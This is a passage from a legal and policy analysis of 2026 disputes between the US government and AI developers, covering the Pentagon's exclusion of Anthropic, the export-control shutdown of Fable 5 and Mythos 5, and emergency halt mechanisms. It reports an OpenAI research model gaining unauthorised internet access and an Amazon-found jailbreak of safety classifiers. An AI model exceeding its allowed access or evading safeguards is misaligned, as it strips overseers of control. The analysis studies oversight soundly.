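The reliability argument weakens as models improve, and a ministry and a developer could deal with it by agreeing to lift the limit once a model passes a demanding test. No test can settle the disagreement about surveillance, which concerns what a government may do to its own citizens, but Congress could. A company's contract is a poor substitute for a statute because it binds only the agencies that use that company's model, and those agencies can take the same task to a rival.

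Another limit of the clause is that it gives the military permission without changing the model, so a developer could sign it and still deliver a model whose training makes it refuse some lawful requests. A ministry that wants the clause's full benefit also has to test each version for refusals.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff that the news site The Information published. Amodei was criticising a competitor, so his remark is weak evidence about the deal. If OpenAI's safety layer can block requests, it could limit the Pentagon more than a contractual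 ban that the supplier cannot monitor. It would also give OpenAI some of the technical control that Pentagon officials said they feared Anthropic having.

Under the January memorandum, any later contract with Google or xAI should contain the clause, and Hegseth's remark suggests that neither company resisted it. But a company can accept the clause and still negotiate safeguards or promises alongside it, so it is impossible to know exactly what Google or xAI conceded without reading the contracts. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

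### From the $200 million agreement to the designations

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's two limits applied throughout, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk.

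The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two. From December to early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The court described these talks as respectful. Both sides also argued in public in January, when Hegseth gave his speech rejecting models that restrict the military and Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies.

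Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

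The government then moved quickly.

- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- **2 March:** Michael wrote a four-page memo setting out the reasons for a designation.
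- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal determination, which relied on two separate laws.
- **4 March:** Anthropic received the notice. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."
- **9 March:** Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

In the same month, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury had already started dropping Claude. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about associating with it. Anthropic estimated that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

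Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could take the milder step of choosing another supplier. But ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from contractors' products, which is the best reason for using a supply chain law. That reason cannot justify Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, because a contractor that uses Claude to write advertisements is not putting it into a weapon. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, held that the law gave Hegseth no authority for the ban.

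### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The government used it to obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023, President Biden used it to require AI developers to report their safety tests, under an executive order that Trump later revoked.

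The Act works best when the government wants more of something that a company already makes. Hegseth wanted Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, so an order for the existing model might only have had to override the terms of use. But if the model's training made it refuse a task, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to retrain it, and it is much less clear that the Act lets the government make a company design a different product. Commerce Department rules also let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

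Hegseth chose the designation instead, but the threat to use the Act hurt the government in court. Lin observed that using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, whereas the designation treated it as a danger. The six-month phase-out raised a similar problem, because the Pentagon planned to keep using a product it called a risk. These positions can be partly reconciled, since a buyer can need a product today and reasonably fear depending on it next year. The government's dealings over Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, are harder to explain. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

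### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to file two cases because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under the newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, go to ordinary trial courts. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) calls the designation under the older law unprecedented.

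| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| The broadest act covered | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Source of the alleged risk | Access to the deployed model, which Anthropic did not have | Restrictions trained into each version |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
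| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

In his March memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also wrote that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and could contain back doors. In California, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to the deployed model and can change Claude only by training a replacement.

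The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had been hostile in the press. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that the designation broke the older law and was arbitrary. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority.

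Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in the D.C. Circuit, saw the risk in Anthropic's training of Claude, including future versions. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles it calls a constitution, and it has disabled some tasks, such as help with making biological weapons. Trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each of which Anthropic would shape.

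This is a better argument than the one about back doors. Armed forces will want the latest models, and testers can miss a rare or hidden refusal. But it applies to every major developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The evidence specific to Anthropic is weaker. The government's repeated example in California was refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but those came from the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security. The two limits in dispute were purely contractual.

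The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas noted that the Pentagon kept buying from Anthropic during the company's years of campaigning for AI safety, and excluded it only after it refused the clause. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years and threatened a designation only after the dispute became public. Volokh quotes Katsas's reasoning at length in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

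The timing does not show whether the government acted because of Anthropic's refusal or its public criticism, since both were in the same statement on 26 February. Michael's memo supports both explanations, because it cites the company's terms of service and its conduct in the press. The courts also applied different legal tests. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

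One of the government's arguments is hard to reconcile with the D.C. ruling. Its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that the company would have been excluded even if it had accepted the clause. If she was right, Anthropic's refusal cannot have been the only reason for excluding it.

The majority was also more lenient about procedure. The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows a delay for urgent reasons of national security. Anthropic said there was no such urgency. The majority held that any mistake had done no harm, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply and, on 3 June, refused to change its mind. That reasoning gives officials little incentive to hear from a company before excluding it, when a hearing is most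 likely to change their decision.

### Do openly declared limits fit the definition?

Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk exists if anyone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The company had told the Pentagon in advance about its limits on the use of its models.

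CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave "manipulate" its dictionary meaning of skilfully arranging or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. The majority wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse to select targets fits the definition, even if it has openly announced the restriction.

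A limit that exists only in the contract fits the law less well, because the developer has not altered the product. The Pentagon can answer that the law covers the risk of manipulation as well as manipulation itself, and that a developer that feels strongly about a limit may train it into a later version. That is possible, but the contract alone is weak evidence that the developer will do so, because a developer that planned to enforce its limit through training would have less need to write it into a contract.

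Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law and did not reach the free speech question. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reports that she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes her as writing that the law targets "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She relied on the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and on the law's legislative history. She did not think Congress meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

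Henderson also objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable would become "not only a risk but a certainty". Whichever company replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

The wording partly supports both sides. Congress wrote "an adversary" and "subvert" in the older law, but "any person" and "manipulate" eight years later. That change favours the majority, as does the fact that "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and "sabotage" in particular suggests hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress's own words point to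 different threats.

Even on the majority's reading, a company's openness about its limits should weigh in its favour. The Secretary must find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and a buyer can plan around a limit it knows about. The Pentagon could have used another company's model for the two forbidden tasks and kept Claude for the rest. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Speed matters in wartime, but if convenience is enough to meet the requirement, the requirement will rarely protect anyone.

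### Where the dispute stands

The 2018 law has largely determined Anthropic's position at the Pentagon since the spring. Lin blocked the other measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could keep working with Anthropic.

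After Lin's final ruling in August, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force, and the September decision left it in place. The Pentagon was therefore still excluding Anthropic four days later, when Amodei signed the White House Accord, in which Anthropic and five other companies agreed with the president on how to control their models.

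On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result.

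For now, other developers have to assume that the Pentagon can treat a refusal as a security risk. This gives the government strong but crude leverage over its contractors. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon exclude a product, but not order the company to change it.

### Terms to settle before depending on one supplier

The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept a clause. It gave its own staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, because it had become too dependent on Claude to stop using it quickly. Contractors had similar trouble, and trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about anything they sold to the government that Claude had helped produce.

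A ministry has the most choice before it signs a contract, when several developers want the work and none of its systems depend on them, so it should agree on limits then. A useful limit describes a task in enough detail for an officer to recognise it. The contract should name the people who will resolve doubts about a limit and state whether an operation can continue in the meantime. If a limit exists because the model is unreliable, the contract can specify the test the model must pass before the limit is lifted. If the two sides disagree about what is right, they are better off discovering this before the model is in use, since the ministry can still buy from someone else.

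Restrictions trained into a model need separate treatment because a contract may not mention them. The supplier could give the ministry a list of the kinds of request the model is meant to refuse, updated with each version. The ministry would test for those refusals and for others, since training can have effects the developer did not intend. The June White House memorandum already directs agencies to stop suppliers from changing or blocking mission systems without approval. A right to keep the last approved version for, say, a year would make that approval meaningful, because the ministry could reject a bad update without losing the service.

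The notice period should be at least as long as the time the ministry needs to switch models. If switching takes six months and the supplier can leave with 30 days' notice, the ministry could be without a model for five months. A ministry can shorten the switch by keeping a second supplier's model approved and occasionally running real work on it. It also needs contractors to report where they have used each model, so that nobody has to spend months finding a model before removing it. European ministries should also plan for a third party cutting off the service, as the US government did in June with two of Anthropic's models.

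Suppliers also need protection, so a developer might want the contract to state that refusing new terms leads to negotiation, then notice, then an orderly transition. A government probably cannot sign away its national security powers, but an agreed sequence would make a sudden blacklisting harder to defend in court. It would also help the ministry, because developers will be more willing to explain what their models cannot do if they are unlikely to be blacklisted for it.

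## Restricting a model in an emergency

A defence contract does not give a ministry the power to restrict a dangerous model that the developer also sells to other customers. The United States has no statute written for that purpose either. In June 2026 the US government used export law instead, and Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

### The shutdown, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners, for finding weaknesses in their own software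 before attackers did.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

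On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat. Trump's adviser David Sacks says that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. It required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

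The letter's ban applied only to foreign persons, which in export law means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. It therefore included those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed people such as a French student in Boston. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic blocked everyone, including Americans.

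Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed restricted.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to warn it quickly of serious flaws.

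The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, dates the return to 30 June, but Anthropic only announced it that day. It promised access "starting tomorrow" and confirmed the return in an update on 1 July. Customers who use the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*.

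### Does a prompt to an American server export anything?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive civilian technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can immediately impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the June letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule meant to keep American goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

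The ban covered people inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, so letting an engineer from India study controlled designs in a Texas office counts as an export to India. Whether answering a foreign person's question through Fable 5 also counts as an export depends on what the government is trying to control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities.

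| What the government controls | Whom it affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can get at them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain such answers | The answer must help someone develop or use a controlled item, and the letter named no such item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

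The June letter restricted use of the models themselves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, argues that this reads the word "release" too broadly, because a user who sends a prompt gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought that BIS lacked that power, or at least that the law was unclear.

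The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This can transfer some of a model's abilities without the weights, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is sound on the wording of the rule, though distillation may be the bigger practical threat. Because distillation takes a huge number of queries, it is a reason to limit query volume and investigate suspicious accounts, but a poor reason to stop a foreign user from asking a single question.

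The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exemption for widely disseminated software. That defence looks weaker because Anthropic's best argument is that users never receive the model, which would make it hard to say that the company has disseminated it.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems closer to right, mainly because Commerce would have to explain away its own published guidance. No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It said the order was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos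 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that lasts 18 days can do a lot of damage and still end before a judge rules on it, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

### Was the order justified?

The government had reason to be alarmed. According to Anthropic, only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, and only safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities in Fable 5. If anyone could remove those safeguards completely, a week's delay might let criminals or a hostile state attack banks and hospitals. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.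 The new classifier partly supports that complaint, since it shows that a fix was possible.

Security agencies were also worried about who had access to Mythos 5. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Anthropic quickly complied with a request to cut off a telecommunications firm, according to a source close to the developer. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The government also reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the evidence for this was unclear and that,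 according to Anthropic, the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

These worries explain the restriction on Mythos 5 better than Amazon's report does. The partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little new.

The remedy was much more severe than the evidence about the flaw warranted. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but a government laboratory could check it by giving other models the same task. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's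 invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also says that CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the demonstration gave attackers no abilities they didn't already have. It does not rule out the possibility that a similar method could have unlocked the model's more dangerous abilities, and officials were entitled to want that checked. According to Anthropic, though, its own teams and outside testers, including American and British government bodies, had already spent a total of thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. An urgent retest was justified, and perhaps a temporary limit on some functions, but a worldwide shutdown needed more evidence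 than the government has made public.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that such a letter does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get. The measure therefore had less review than a routine licence, even though it was harsher and faster.

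By 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter calling on the administration to reverse the restrictions, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, feared that American companies would stop building models that help defenders find flaws, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. The signatories could not determine how dangerous Amazon's bypass was, but they are well placed to judge what defenders lost. Officials should have taken that loss into account, because attackers could keep using other models.

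### Steps short of a shutdown

If officials had had more remedies to choose from, they could have matched the restriction to what they knew. The four steps below are a proposal that no government has adopted, and their time limits are illustrative.

| Remedy | Evidence to require | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Private fix within, say, 72 hours | A credible report that the developer or a government tester can reproduce | A written record; the developer can ask for more time |
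| Limit on functions, such as sending all hacking-related requests to a weaker model | A government test showing that the flaw gives users more than existing models do | A senior official approves it; testers repeat the test within a week |
| Limit on users, such as vetted organisations only | Evidence that the flaw works for many harmful tasks, or that a hostile group has access | An independent panel within a week, then every month |
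| Full suspension | Evidence of severe harm, under way or imminent, that no smaller step would prevent | A judge within 72 hours, in private if necessary; it lapses after 14 days unless renewed |

Officials should be able to skip steps. If a hostile state were using a model to attack a power grid, officials could suspend it immediately and let the judge review the evidence afterwards.

A severity scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic has been drafting since June with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, could help officials choose a response. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could obtain it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure, which supports fixing it privately. But a developer should not make the final decision on its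 own score, so a government tester needs to be able to give a different one.

Restricting only certain functions would have spared most customers in June. Legion builds legal software and presumably had little use for Fable 5's hacking capabilities. Defenders would still have lost a useful tool for a while. The classifiers already sorted requests by subject, so Anthropic could perhaps have set them to block more while it worked on a more precise fix.

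The government used limits on users only later. On the day the government allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identifies the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step". Such limits keep a model available to those who most need it for defence. They also let officials decide which companies get the best tools before their competitors, so the list of permitted users should have published criteria and an expiry date.

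Every order should also explain how it can end. The June letter applied "until further notice". Two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the factual basis of the order and whether other available models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would lift the restriction, and who would decide. An official who cannot answer those questions in a page or two is probably not ready to order a suspension.

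### Rasser's agency, tested against June

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security risks of frontier models and has its own legal authority to impose emergency remedies. It would have proper funding, safeguards against capture and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. The same process would apply to every developer whose model raised comparable concerns. Rasser responds to the fear that industry would capture such an agency by arguing that the existing system is already open to capture, because one company's unvalidated claim about another's product can lead to a shutdown.

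The June facts support Rasser on that point. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells AI services, and some of the other companies that called officials may have been competitors. Their motives would have mattered less if an agency had been required to reproduce the reported flaw before acting. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown, had already confirmed that another public model, GPT-5.5, showed the same level of capability. A government team with the report and access to both models could plausibly have completed at least that part of the check over a weekend.

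But the United States already had a testing body, CAISI, which Kessler described as the place where the government assesses such risks. Anthropic had also worked with the government on testing Fable 5 before its release. In June, though, no rule required officials to get a test result and show it to the company before restricting a model. Congress could impose that rule on CAISI and the Commerce Department without creating an agency, although a new agency might be better protected from political pressure.

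That protection would matter, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the June order, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company. A statute could give the agency's head a fixed term and require published reasons. It would also have to stop other departments from bypassing the agency, because a determined administration would otherwise have Commerce send an "is informed" letter whenever the agency declined to act.

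Emergency restrictions would be hardest to handle when the evidence is secret intelligence. If the suspicion of Chinese use was right and came from an intercepted message, the agency would need staff cleared to see the message, and Anthropic might never learn enough to contest the evidence. A judge who could examine it in private would give the company some protection, though less than an open hearing would.

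Kessler sees less need for new law. He told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He said developers now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order. That threat may well secure cooperation quickly, but it leaves developers unsure what evidence will trigger a shutdown, and a company that expects a shutdown may hesitate to tell officials about a flaw. Congress could fix both problems by giving companies that report promptly a set time to repair the flaw. It could also borrow from the EU's AI Act, which already lets the AI Office restrict or recall a model.

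### When the developer runs the halt

A developer can stop activities that an export order may not cover, such as a training run staffed by Americans. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, it described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Anthropic took more than four hours to cut off public access after receiving the Commerce Department's letter, although it probably spent part of that time on talks and legal advice.

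The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to halt. OpenAI's engineers noticed the unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand it until July. After a delay that long, it makes little difference whether the switch takes 35 seconds or an hour. An agent may also do its damage within the 35 seconds, or leave programs on other companies' computers that keep running after it stops. A halt system therefore needs alarms that reach someone with the authority to use it, and a plan for cleaning up afterwards.

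Another weakness of a voluntary pause is that the company decides when it starts and ends. Each week of a pause costs the company money and gives rivals time, so executives may pause too late or restart too early. An outside body could reduce that risk without controlling the pause itself, by watching unannounced drills, checking the logs to confirm that every job stopped, and reviewing the reasons for restarting. Giving the government control would be worse in one respect, because officials usually know less than the engineers about what a sudden stop might break.

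### Why no order recalls published weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because every user depended on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no accounts to close and no complete list of who has a copy. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Classifiers are also little help, because anyone running a private copy can leave them out.

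Commerce might also have no power over published weights, even in the United States, because export law's exemption for widely disseminated software fits them much better than it fits Fable 5. It has even less power over a developer in China. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. If so, they are an alternative that American export controls cannot cut off.

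On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint test of the model by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten with their system-level safeguards turned off. Kimi K3 also failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 separate tasks. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas the developer of a closed model can turn that model's system-level safeguards back on.

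Governments can still make a published model harder to use by forbidding companies within their jurisdiction to host it or ordering download sites to remove it. Such orders would deter many casual users, because running a model of Kimi K3's size takes a large and expensive set of AI chips. A hostile state or a well-funded criminal group with its own copy and chips would keep using it. To prevent that, a government has to act before publication, by testing the model and persuading or requiring the developer to hold back the weights. The British and American testers reported on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline. That gave defenders a short warning, but neither government had authority over Moonshot.

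## Legal limits on joint oversight by the United States and Europe

The British and American report on Kimi K3 shows that two governments can test a model together without a treaty. Fuller joint oversight would be harder. Suppose an American developer is about to release a new model, and CAISI, the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute all want to test it, share their results, accept each other's findings and order the same fix. A different law obstructs each step, and EU law puts some of the model's users entirely outside the AI Office's reach.

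### Defence and national security in European law

The EU has only the powers that its member states gave it by treaty, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". To get the kind of specialist help that CAISI gets from other American agencies, the AI Office would have to ask the security agencies of 27 governments, which it cannot instruct.

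Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU gives member states two further rights. First, a member state may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If the French defence ministry found a dangerous flaw in the new model, for example, it could try to keep the finding from the AI Office. Second, a member state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of, and trade in, arms, munitions and war material. This second right matters less here. It covers products on a list that governments drew up in 1958, and member states may not use it to distort competition in goods without a specifically military purpose. It would therefore be hard to apply this right to a model that banks also buy.

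The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which is a poor basis for regulating armies. Article 2, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Recital 24 justifies the military part of this exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law.

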